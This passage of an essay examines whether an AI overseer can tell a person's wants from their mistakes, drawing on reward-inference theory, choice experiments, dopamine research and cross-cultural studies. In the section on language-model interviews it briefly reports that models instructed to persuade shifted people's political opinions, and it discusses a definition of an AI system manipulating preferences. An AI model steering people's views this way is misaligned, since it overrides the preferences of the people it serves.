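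| Explanation | "Were you right to stay in bed?" | "Were you right to sign up?" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to run and gives in to sleep | No | Yes |
| Wants to sleep and signs up to look good | Yes | Yes |
| Misjudges on Sunday how tired they will be | Yes | No |

The table assumes that by evening the temptation has passed, that nobody else will see the answers, and that the person still remembers the morning. Someone who has forgotten how tired they were might answer "no" and "yes" even though staying in bed was the right choice, and the overseer would put them in the first row.

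A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a general version of this method. The same goals and beliefs lie behind what a person does and what they approve of, but some biases affect only one. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their statements. The overseer can attribute differences between actions and approval to bias. The commenter accepted that this would reduce the need for normative assumptions without removing it. The method also misses any error that affects both actions and approval. For example, someone who has absorbed the idea that everyone ought to run will sign up for runs and also say they want to go.

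How the overseer should interpret an answer depends on the error rates it assumes. Suppose it starts with even odds and assumes that 90% of people who want to run would say so, and that 30% of people who would rather sleep would also claim to want the run. A "yes" then raises the probability that the person wants to run from 50% to 75%. If the overseer had assumed the two rates the other way round, the same "yes" would lower it to 25%. Asking twenty times adds very little, because someone who says "yes" out of vanity will say it every time. No record of lie-ins and answers can show which rates are right.

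### Happiness is only one thing to ask about

The overseer also has to decide what to ask. In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier. One choice was between an $80,000 job that allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a $140,000 job that allows six.

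People's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. They chose the option with more money more often than they expected it to make them happier. Besides expected happiness, the sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status they expected from each option helped explain their choices. Agreement was lowest in scenarios modeled on decisions that students considered important in their own lives.

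An overseer that treated expected happiness as the reward function would count those disagreements as mistakes. Someone who takes a harder job for their family's sake would probably object. But a person who takes the $140,000 job and then sleeps badly for years may well have made a mistake, and the survey can't separate the two cases. The survey also compares only two kinds of self-report, since nobody had to take either job.

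### Where self-reports go wrong

People seem to be worse at explaining their choices than at making them. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. Later studies of rows of similar items have often found a preference for the middle instead, so the preference for the right may not be general. The broader finding, that people confidently give wrong reasons, has held up better.

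*Choice blindness* is one example. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. The same group later found the effect with jam, tea and political opinions. Other laboratories have found it too, although the share of people who notice varies a lot.

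These results cast more doubt on people's explanations for their choices than on their stated preferences. The faces were often similar and nothing was at stake, and a person who invents a reason for preferring a face may still have had a real preference. But an overseer that wants to know whether a lie-in was a mistake needs an explanation, which is less reliable.

People also have trouble seeing their own biases. Emily Pronin and colleagues found in 2002 that people rate themselves as less biased than the average American. Later studies have replicated this result, which is known as the *bias blind spot*. So an overseer might learn more about a person's planner from their friends than from the person, provided the friends know what the person was trying to do.

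It is less clear how much the order of questions distorts people's answers. When students in a well-known 1988 study were asked how happy they were with life and then how often they went on dates, their two answers were almost unrelated. The answers were strongly related when the dating question came first. A 2005 review by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that such effects are usually small. An overseer can also measure them by changing the order of the questions, which doesn't work for vanity or false memories.

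### Showing people their own contradictions

Some economists try to improve on a single answer by showing people where their answers conflict and letting them decide what to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted their choices between gambles to be made according to certain rules. One rule was transitivity, which means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get A over C. About 85% accepted each of the six standard rules, while only about 10% accepted control rules that were the opposite. Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. People who wanted to follow a rule were no less likely to break it than people who didn't.

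Finally, participants saw each violation next to the rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| What people did about a violation | Standard rules (468 violations) | Opposite rules (124 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 11% |

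Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. An overseer needs this kind of evidence because the participants chose the standard and judged their own choices by it. But 20% changed their choices to fit an absurd rule, which suggests that some people were simply following the rules they were given.

The results also differ greatly between rules. One rule is that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when C is unavailable. In 78% of violations of this rule, people changed their choices to fit it. They did so in only 34% of violations of *independence*, the rule that people's choices break in the Allais paradox. In an online version with 500 people, the figure was 31% for independence and 31% for its opposite. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to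 fit independence as to drop it. Those who scored above average did the two about equally often, which is some evidence against the idea that careful thought leads people to the rule.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People revised their choices significantly more often for a rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about unavailable options. Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about unavailable options on 451 new participants online. People who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect appeared again, but it was much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. About half of the online participants also accepted the opposite rule at the start, so many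 may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

People seem to make more consistent choices when they have more time and simpler rules. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), 596 students made hypothetical retirement investments and then reconsidered choices that conflicted. Among the 237 who returned for another session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of possible cases, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. To check whether students were just changing any choice they were asked about, the researchers also had them reconsider choices that were consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones.

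That check rules out aimless changes, but students may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency. A better test is whether they ended up with the same choices in both sessions. Their initial choices matched across sessions 68.1% of the time and their final choices 72.2%, a statistically clear but small increase. Consistency rose far more within each session than between sessions, so reflection removed contradictions more successfully than it uncovered a stable preference.

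### A different procedure, the opposite verdict

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original experiment made the rules look too good. They left out the absurd opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and let people review all their choices about a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. They also used gambles that people might have a reason to choose against the rule, such as these:

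| Chance | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but Gamble 1 offers a 42% chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only 38%. A standard rule therefore recommends Gamble 1. Someone who follows it has a 20% chance of winning nothing and knowing that Gamble 2 would have won them €30. A person who hates such regret might choose Gamble 2 on purpose.

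Herweg and colleagues studied 237 participants and four rules, and found about 240 cases in which they could clearly tell a mistake from a deliberate violation. In 70% of these cases, people broke the rule, kept breaking it after the review and declined to adopt it. The other 30% were mistakes that people corrected. For the rule in the example, mistakes and deliberate violations were about equally common.

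The studies differ in too many ways for us to say why they reached opposite conclusions. One difference is that Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who rejected the rule from the start. Herweg and colleagues included those people, but also chose gambles that gave participants a reason to break the rules.

Showing people arguments doesn't settle what they want either. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais-type choices and then showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen. Many still broke the independence rule afterward. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but Bayle and colleagues and Herweg and colleagues both cite recent, larger experiments that found the same. We can't tell from this alone whether people reject the rule or don't understand it. Bayle and colleagues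 suggest that people may reject independence, and that they may also fail to recognize violations of the more complicated rules. The difference matters because an overseer should respect a rejection but could help with a misunderstanding.

### What would the person say after thinking it over?

Many philosophers identify what is good for a person with *reflective endorsement*, or what the person would want after thinking clearly and learning the relevant facts. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball rely on a version of this idea when they assume that people's reconsidered choices are closer to what they would want under ideal conditions. They acknowledge that moving partway toward those conditions might not bring the choices any closer. Their students' final choices became slightly more alike across sessions, but both sessions used the same procedure, and a different one might have led the same students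 to different choices.

Suppose the person who skips the run can reflect in one of two ways. They could spend an evening reviewing their attendance record, conclude that they aren't a morning person, and leave the club. Or they could run with a friend every morning for a month, come to love it, and ask the friend to keep knocking. Neither way involves false information or faulty reasoning. But the month of running changes the person, so it is unclear whether it reveals what they wanted all along or gives them a new want.

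Asking the person which procedure they trust wouldn't settle this, because after either one they may favor the procedure they have just been through. Similarly, asking on Sunday couldn't settle whether Sunday's choice should count. Choosing between the two procedures requires a normative assumption about which kind of reflection counts, like the assumptions about the planner.

An overseer could avoid the choice by acting only on conclusions that several reasonable procedures share, much as Bernheim and Rangel follow a person's choices only where those choices agree. This would probably rule out the degenerate pairs, since hardly anyone would conclude after reflection that they want the opposite of everything they do. In the case above, the overseer would still not know whether to wake the person up.

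### Interviews by language models

Language models make it practical to ask people far more than a questionnaire could cover. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, presented at a conference in 2025, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a model interview people on topics such as which articles they would like to read and when it is acceptable to steal food. The model wrote its own questions and followed up on the answers. These interviews often predicted people's later judgments better than instructions the people wrote themselves, and took no more effort from them.

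The test was whether the model could predict the person's further answers. An interview helps when someone has trouble putting a preference into words, but it will also contain any error that runs through all their answers. If the person with the alarm says they love running, the model may correctly predict that they will say so again tomorrow, even if they don't love it.

Language models also ease a difficulty that Armstrong described in 2020. To learn from what people say about their wants and biases, a machine needs a rough idea of what a want or a bias is. Otherwise it can't tell a sincere statement from a joke or an exaggeration. Language models have learned from human writing how people usually interpret each other, so they would interpret "I hate myself for staying in bed" much as a friend would. But they have also learned the normative assumptions behind that interpretation, and in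 hard cases people's own assumptions conflict.

An interviewer can also change the answers. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had about 77,000 people in Britain talk with language models about political issues, and found that models instructed to persuade could shift people's opinions in a single conversation. An interviewer meant only to learn what people want isn't instructed to persuade them, but it still chooses which considerations to raise. If someone begins by saying they want to run and ends by saying they would rather sleep, the conversation may have cleared up a confusion or created a new preference.

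Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes them into situations where their behavior serves their own reward function very badly. By this definition, talking someone out of running is manipulation if they really wanted to run. To apply the definition, the overseer would need to know the person's reward function before the conversation began.

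## Can brain data separate a want from a mistake?

People explain their choices badly partly because they can't observe the processes that produce them. An overseer that could observe those processes would have information that no record of behavior contains. Theorem 1 allows any planner that turns the reward function into the observed policy, however it does so, but most of those planners don't describe how a brain works.

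### Two programs for one poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice. She holds two kings, and the shared cards include another king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, and he is playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, so the better hand will take the money.

If Alice wants money, calling makes sense because only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold would beat her. But she might be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Calling then makes sense if she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair of tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Both lead Alice to call, but she runs a different program in each case.

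| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| She estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behavior |
| She calls if that chance is | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Her estimate in this hand | About 99.9% | Low |

Anyone who can read the program can tell what Alice wants. Watching her play other hands would help too, especially one in which she knew Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret such behavior already make many normative assumptions. If she called with a hand she knew would lose, she might want to lose or play badly by mistake.

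Reading the program can separate a want from a mistake only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the number labeled "chance of winning" in the second program is really Alice's chance of losing. The instructions are the same, but the program now describes someone who wants money and thinks Bob is bluffing.

A researcher could check the label by running the program on thousands of hands. If Alice usually wins when the number is high, it probably represents her chance of winning. This check makes a mild assumption about the planner, that Alice's estimates are roughly accurate.

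Brains are much harder to check because neurons aren't labeled and nobody can rerun the same part of a person's life many times. Armstrong also expects individual biases and preferences to share much of the same machinery. For example, the moral concern with purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. The brain also probably has no single reward function, in which case there may be no such variable to label.

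### What dopamine measures

The best-known candidate for a labeled variable in the brain is the activity of neurons that release dopamine. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys and found that they fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then did not arrive, their activity fell below its normal level.

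This pattern matches the *reward prediction error*, a quantity that learning programs use to update their expectations:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is what the learner expected from the old situation, V(s′) is what it expects from the new one, and γ discounts V(s′). Someone who expects a run to be worth 1 and finds it worth 2 has an error of +1. Someone who has loved running for years expects 2, gets 2, and has an error of zero. A weak dopamine response can therefore mean that a person got exactly the pleasure they expected.

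Even a perfect record of these errors can leave a person's goal unclear. The two people from the discussion of potential shaping make the same choices, although one likes running and the other likes signing up. Suppose both expect to run once they have signed up, and neither discounts future rewards.

| | Likes running | Likes signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Value of signing up and then running | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
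| Error on Monday if they run | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Error on Monday if they stay in bed | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |

The rewards that cancel out in their choices also cancel out in their prediction errors. With a lottery for places, prediction errors would tell the two people apart, since winning a place would pleasantly surprise the person who likes running (+0.9) and disappoint the other (−0.9). But their decisions to enter the lottery would already tell them apart. To learn more than behavior shows in the ordinary case, the overseer has to measure the reward itself.

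Dopamine also does more than track reward. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) report that groups of dopamine neurons carry information about what was unexpected, as well as whether it was better or worse than expected.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain has separate systems for *wanting*, the pull toward a reward, and *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, so researchers can estimate liking from their faces. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine in reward areas stopped eating and needed tube feeding to survive, but still licked their lips at sugar. Mice with extra dopamine worked harder for sugar without showing more signs of liking it.

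An animal can want something it does not like at all. In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, when rats approached an electrified rod. Some rats kept returning to touch the rod, although it shocked them each time. An overseer that inferred the rats' goals from their behavior would help them reach the rod.

Addiction may be a human version of this. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so that craving grows even if the pleasure doesn't. The evidence for lasting sensitization is stronger in animals than in people, but treatment for Parkinson's disease provides a human case. Some Parkinson's drugs act directly on dopamine receptors. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, buying,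 eating or sexual behavior in 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of the others.

This evidence can help explain why the person turns off the alarm. If they feel a strong urge to stay in bed at six in the morning but get little pleasure from it, staying in bed looks more like a craving than a considered choice.

But to call the lie-in a mistake for that reason, the overseer has to assume that liking matters and wanting doesn't. In the survey by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, people also cared about purpose, family and control over their lives. Someone who nurses a sick parent for years may enjoy little of it and still not regret it. The assumption could also reverse the overseer's conclusion in the alarm example. Hardly anyone enjoys getting up for a run in the dark, so an overseer who judged by pleasure at that moment would call getting up the mistake.

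Finding the physical cause of a want doesn't show whether the want is a mistake either. Most people would say that a drug-induced urge to gamble isn't what the patient really wants. But dopamine drugs can also relieve apathy in some patients, and few people would dismiss a renewed interest in friends and hobbies because a drug caused it.

### Habits, plans and the two-step task

Brain data might also help separate what people do out of habit from what they do to reach a goal. A *model-free* learner repeats whatever led to reward before, while a *model-based* learner chooses by working out what each action is likely to lead to. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the two behave differently.

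Each round has two steps. The person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A usually leads to a pink screen and B to a blue one, but 30% of the time each leads to the other screen. The person then picks one of two options on that screen and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the person has to keep learning which options are best.

A round is informative when someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before a win. A model-based learner reasons that the blue screen is now more attractive and that B is the better way to reach it. For this learner, if the win raises the value of the blue screen by 0.1, it raises the value of A by 0.03 and of B by 0.07.

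The 17 participants' choices reflected both model-free and model-based values. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. The best-fitting model added the two values together, with a median weight of 61% on the model-free value and 39% on the model-based one.

Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives many dopamine signals, reflected both model-free and model-based value, and it reflected model-based value more in people whose choices were more model-based. The researchers had expected the activity to follow the model-free prediction error alone. If it had, an overseer could have read the habitual part of a decision from one place in the brain.

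Later work has made a simple division between planning and habit still less likely. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, raised people's dopamine levels and found that they relied more on planning, so dopamine doesn't only support habits. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes a learner that stores which situations tend to follow each action and combines this with their current values. This learner uses much the same circuitry as a habit and doesn't simulate the future, but it can adapt to some changes as a planner would.

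A more direct sign of habit may exist elsewhere. In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues reported a dopamine signal in one part of the mouse striatum that reinforces repeating an action regardless of its value. If people have a similar signal, an overseer might find that someone reaches for the alarm mainly because they have done so before. That would be evidence against a strong desire for sleep, but not evidence that the person wants to run, since people can have habits even when they want nothing in particular.

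A habit isn't necessarily a mistake, either. *Of goals and habits* describes model-free learning as robust and requiring little computation, but inflexible when circumstances change. Someone who drives home by habit saves effort and usually gets where they want to go. In the two-step task, the researchers can call a habitual choice worse because they know that the aim is to win money, which the scan doesn't show.

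### Predicting choices from brain activity

Brain data could also replace choices an overseer never sees. In 2014, Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned people who were looking at pictures of snacks without deciding anything, and later let them choose between snacks. Models linking the scans to the choices could predict choices about new snacks and by new groups of people. The predictions beat chance, which showed that the approach is feasible, but they were far from reliable for a single choice. Snacks are also an easy case, because people know how the snacks taste.

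Brain activity may sometimes contain information that choices don't. *When Brain Beats Behavior* reports a study in which people decided whether to support crowdfunding projects. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted each person's choice before they could indicate it. It also helped forecast which projects would raise enough money online weeks later, whereas the participants' choices did not.

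Both studies tested how well the brain signal predicted the choices of either the participants or the public. As Christiano pointed out, predictive accuracy is the wrong target for an overseer that wants to correct people's choices. The overseer could train its model only on choices it considers sound, such as those people make when rested and well informed. But someone would have to decide which choices are sound, as in supervised reward inference.

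The brain signal that represents value also depends on how researchers ask people about their preferences. In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, participants chose between combinations of two milkshakes in different amounts. Activity in the ventral striatum, the midbrain and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, was higher for combinations they preferred and similar for combinations they liked equally. Participants' money bids for the same milkshakes confirmed these preferences, but during bidding the activity appeared in other areas. If the two signals ever disagreed, an overseer would have to choose which one to treat as the measure of value.

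### Where in the brain would a mistake be?

Brain data can greatly narrow the set of possible planners. The degenerate pairs fit any behavior but describe the brain poorly. A person with no wants shouldn't have graded brain signals that change with hunger and guide their choices. The greedy planner needs a reward for each exact action the person takes, but researchers instead find values that people learn from food, money and other outcomes. The pair with both signs flipped is harder to exclude, because an observer could relabel every reward in the brain as a penalty. Assuming that sugar is usually pleasant and injury usually unpleasant is probably enough to fix the sign, and few people would object to that assumption.

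Researchers can also trace a bias to a stage of the decision. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, let monkeys choose between juices offered one after the other. The monkeys chose a juice more often when it was offered second than when both were offered at once. Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex suggested that this bias arose while the monkeys compared the offers, after they had assigned each one a value. Judged by those assigned values, the bias led the monkeys to get less value on average.

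This is about as close as brain data has come to identifying a mistake. It relies on the rule that the values assigned before the comparison are what the monkey wants, and anything that enters later is error. The rule is reasonable for juice, since few people would defend a preference for whichever juice comes second. But for the person with the alarm, the warmth of the bed probably affects the value of staying there before any comparison. Under the rule, the pull of the bed would then count as a want, and a critic who considers it a temptation could move the line between want and error to an earlier stage.

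The brain may also hold several values for the same thing. In 2025, Paul Masset, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates, over periods of seconds. Suppose something similar were true of people over days, and half of the neurons multiplied a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay while the other half multiplied it by 0.5. Getting up on Monday has a value of −8, and the benefit of the run, which comes on Tuesday, has a value of 11.

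| | Sunday: benefit against cost | Monday: benefit against cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient neurons | 8.91 against 7.20 | 9.90 against 8 | Signs up and runs |
| Impatient neurons | 2.75 against 4.00 | 5.50 against 8 | Never signs up |
| Average of both | 5.83 against 5.60 | 7.70 against 8 | Signs up and stays in bed |

Neither group of neurons would change its ranking from one day to the next, but the ranking based on their average valuation would. An overseer with this recording would know why the person signs up and then stays in bed, but it would still have to decide whether to serve the patient valuation, the impatient one or the average.

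### Do economists need brains?

Some economists reject the whole approach. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011, in circulation since 2005) that brain science can't refute economic models, because those models make no claims about the brain. An economist who says that someone maximizes utility means only that the person's choices are consistent in a certain way, so a brain scan that found no maximizing wouldn't contradict the claim.

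They also deny that brain data could show what is good for people, since standard economics judges people's welfare by their choices. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides defending the same position, argues that neuroeconomics offers no alternative to this standard.

Neuroeconomists reply that several models often fit the same choices but disagree about what people would do in new conditions, so evidence about the mechanism can help choose between them. In Econlib's *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* (2006), Bryan Caplan agrees that neuroscience can't contradict basic economics but thinks it can fill in details, such as whether people value money directly. This matters for estimates of present bias because, if people care only about what they later buy, their choices about when to be paid are weak evidence of their impatience. In *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (2009),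 Schipper argues that economists already use evidence other than choices, because the standard theory contains elements that no choice procedure can reveal.

Gul and Pesendorfer may be largely right when an economist only wants to predict purchases. But an overseer needs more than predictions. In the poker example, both Alices call, yet the overseer should help one win the hand and the other lose it. Gul and Pesendorfer's objection about welfare is stronger, because none of the studies above found in the brain a standard of what is good for a person. But revealed preference, the standard they prefer, is also a normative assumption.

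Brain data may be most useful for applying a standard that people already accept. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people make without understanding their options, and a recording could show when that happens. If a scan showed that the person with the alarm never thinks of the run's benefits at six in the morning, most people would agree that something had gone wrong, and a reminder might be enough to help. If the scan showed instead that the person considers the benefits, gives them 84% of their Sunday weight and stays in bed, the overseer would still have to ask whether that 84% is a mistake.

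## Do patterns shared across cultures supply the missing assumption?

Most people who hear about someone who signs up for a run every Sunday and stays in bed every Monday have a guess about why, and their guesses often agree. Theorem 1 makes this agreement puzzling, because it implies that people, like machines, can't infer a goal from behavior alone. If ten people each picked one of the three explanations of the alarm at random, the chance that all ten would pick the same one would be about 1 in 20,000. When people agree far more often than that, something besides the behavior must be guiding them.

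Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the missing piece is a set of shared normative assumptions. People also have one source of evidence that an outside overseer lacks, their own experience of wanting to do something and failing. But to use that experience to interpret a neighbor's behavior, they have to assume that the neighbor's mind works like theirs, and they can't establish that by watching the neighbor.

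An overseer might adopt whatever assumptions people share across cultures. It could look for them in how people choose, or in how they interpret one another's choices.

### Choices that look alike everywhere

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how choices between gambles depart from expected utility theory. For example, most people care more about the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than about the difference between a 51% and a 52% chance. The original evidence came from students and faculty in three countries, and at most 141 people answered any question.

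Ruggeri (2020) and an international team put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* reports that 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions replicated the 1979 results in the pooled data, though the effects were mostly smaller. The weakest effect was the tendency to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses. One of the contrasts that tested it replicated in only 16% of the countries.

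Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices, but expected utility theory could also account for 44%. The most common result for an individual was that five of the 13 contrasts fit prospect theory alone. So an overseer that assumed any one person showed the whole pattern would usually be wrong, even though the pattern appears in every country.

Choices about waiting for money show a similar mixture. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries about hypothetical choices for *The globalizability of temporal discounting*. Participants in the United States first chose between $500 now and $550 in twelve months. If they took the $500, the later amount rose to $600, and if they took the $500 again, it rose to $750. Other questions tested for present bias and four more inconsistencies, such as demanding a larger premium to wait for a gain than to postpone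 a payment.

In every country studied, people discounted the future and all the inconsistencies appeared. On a scale from 0 to 19, where 19 means always preferring gains now and payments later, national averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. But differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in these scores and at most 8% in any one inconsistency. Overall, 54% of participants showed at least one inconsistency.

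### A universal bias or a universal want?

An overseer can't conclude that a pattern belongs in the planner just because it appears in 61 countries, since wants can be universal too. Almost everyone likes sweet food, just as almost everyone forgets things, but liking sweet food isn't a mistake.

The survey shows that the same choice can mean different things in different economies. If prices are rising by 50% a year, $550 in twelve months will buy what about $367 buys today, so taking $500 now requires no impatience. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people discounted gains much more steeply where inflation was very high, and they call such choices rational in a bad financial environment. People in high-inflation countries were also less likely to show most of the inconsistencies, probably because they took the money now whatever the question. An overseer that counted inconsistencies as errors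 would rate them as more rational than people elsewhere, even though they may only have faced a simpler decision.

Comparing many people helps a little if the overseer assumes that they all share one planner. This rules out the indifferent planner, which returns the same policy for every reward function and so can't explain why people behave differently. But even with more countries in the survey, the greedy planner still fits everyone if each person wants exactly what they do. The sign flip also still fits, as it did when one person used the same planner across tasks.

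### How people read effort

Shared ways of interpreting other people are more promising, because an interpretation already says which part of an action was a want. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that people everywhere start from one simple theory of each other. They assume that others choose whatever offers the greatest reward after subtracting its cost:

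U = R − C.

If someone climbs to a high shelf for an orange when an apple is within easy reach, an observer can conclude that they really want the orange. Taking the apple would reveal much less, since it might only mean that the orange wasn't worth the climb. A refusal, by contrast, reveals more when the favor is easy. Someone who won't do an easy favor probably doesn't care much, but they may turn down a hard one even if they care a great deal.

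Young children reason like this. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, five-year-olds saw a puppet take crackers when crackers and cookies were equally close, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had taken each once, but the children said it preferred crackers. In another, two-year-olds watched two puppets refuse to help operate a toy. One puppet had made the toy work on its first try, and the other had needed several tries. The children judged the less skilled puppet nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it.

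Some of these patterns may begin in infancy. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. *Better Together* (2024) reports that 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds on average when an agent took a hard route to its goal, and for 8.1 seconds when it took an easy route to the same goal.

The theory also contains the kind of normative assumption an overseer needs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of costs and rewards can explain the same behavior, since people may enjoy an action and dislike its result. They suggest that observers assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, unless that fails to explain what the person did.

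Two very different sets of rewards fit the unused membership in the gym example, and this default favors the set in which exercise is unpleasant and the benefit comes later. But an overseer relying on the default would be wrong about anyone who runs purely for pleasure, unless it saw behavior that the default couldn't explain.

### The same blind spot

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that their theory describes how people *think* others act, which may differ from how others actually act. To allow for errors, they assume that observers expect a plan's probability to be proportional to exp(U/κ), where a larger κ means more random choices. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/κ. If they are right, the assumption that people share is close to the one that most IRL methods already make, and it has the same weakness.

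Suppose getting up costs the person in the alarm example 8 units and the run is worth 9. An observer who reasons only from costs and rewards sees them refuse every Monday and concludes that the run is worth less than 8 to them, and that they sign up on Sundays for some other reason, such as looking good. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a similar error in everyday life. When a friend fails to do us a small favor, we may conclude that they don't care, when in fact they wanted to help but planned badly.

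People also explain each other's behavior in other ways, such as by temptation. Participants in one of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's experiments used it to explain a detour to the donut shop. But observers then need a way to decide when to blame temptation and when to infer a lack of interest, and the calculus of costs and rewards doesn't provide one.

### A test in the Bolivian Amazon

Most research on how people infer goals comes from a few rich countries. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in Bolivia with the Tsimane', who live by farming and foraging, and with residents of San Borja, the nearest market town. Participants watched pairs of short videos in which a woman moved her hands. In one video, she made an ordinary movement, such as wiping her hands. In the other, she either made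 a similar movement where it could achieve nothing or repeated the ordinary one three times. Participants chose which movement was meant to communicate. Someone who expects people to act efficiently should pick the movement that makes no practical sense.

| Share choosing the unusual movement | US adults | San Borja | Tsimane' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in a place where it achieves nothing | 84% | 61% | 56% |
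| Repeated movement | 91% | 76% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so all three groups leaned the same way, though the Tsimane' only slightly. When Royka and colleagues asked instead whether someone else was in the room, the groups differed less. After a movement that was misplaced and repeated, 95% of American answers and 79% of Tsimane' answers were that someone was with the woman. The Tsimane' participants' weaker results may reflect less experience with experiments or a different understanding of the task.

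This is good evidence that people in quite different societies expect actions to serve a purpose efficiently. But it covers only three populations and very simple goals, and nobody had to decide whether the woman was making a mistake.

### Where interpretations differ

Explanations of more complicated behavior vary more across cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same acts. American adults more often referred to a person's character, while Indian adults more often referred to duties and circumstances. In one story, a lawyer has a motorcycle accident, leaves his injured passenger at a hospital and goes on to court, and the passenger later dies. Americans tended to call the lawyer irresponsible or too ambitious, while Indians tended to mention his duty to be in court.

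An overseer that accepted the American explanation might remind the lawyer to look after other people, while one that accepted the Indian explanation might help him postpone the hearing. The two groups' explanations differed much less among children than among adults, and Miller attributed the difference to cultural ideas about what a person is, not to differences in information or ability. So people seem to learn at least part of how they interpret each other from the society they grow up in.

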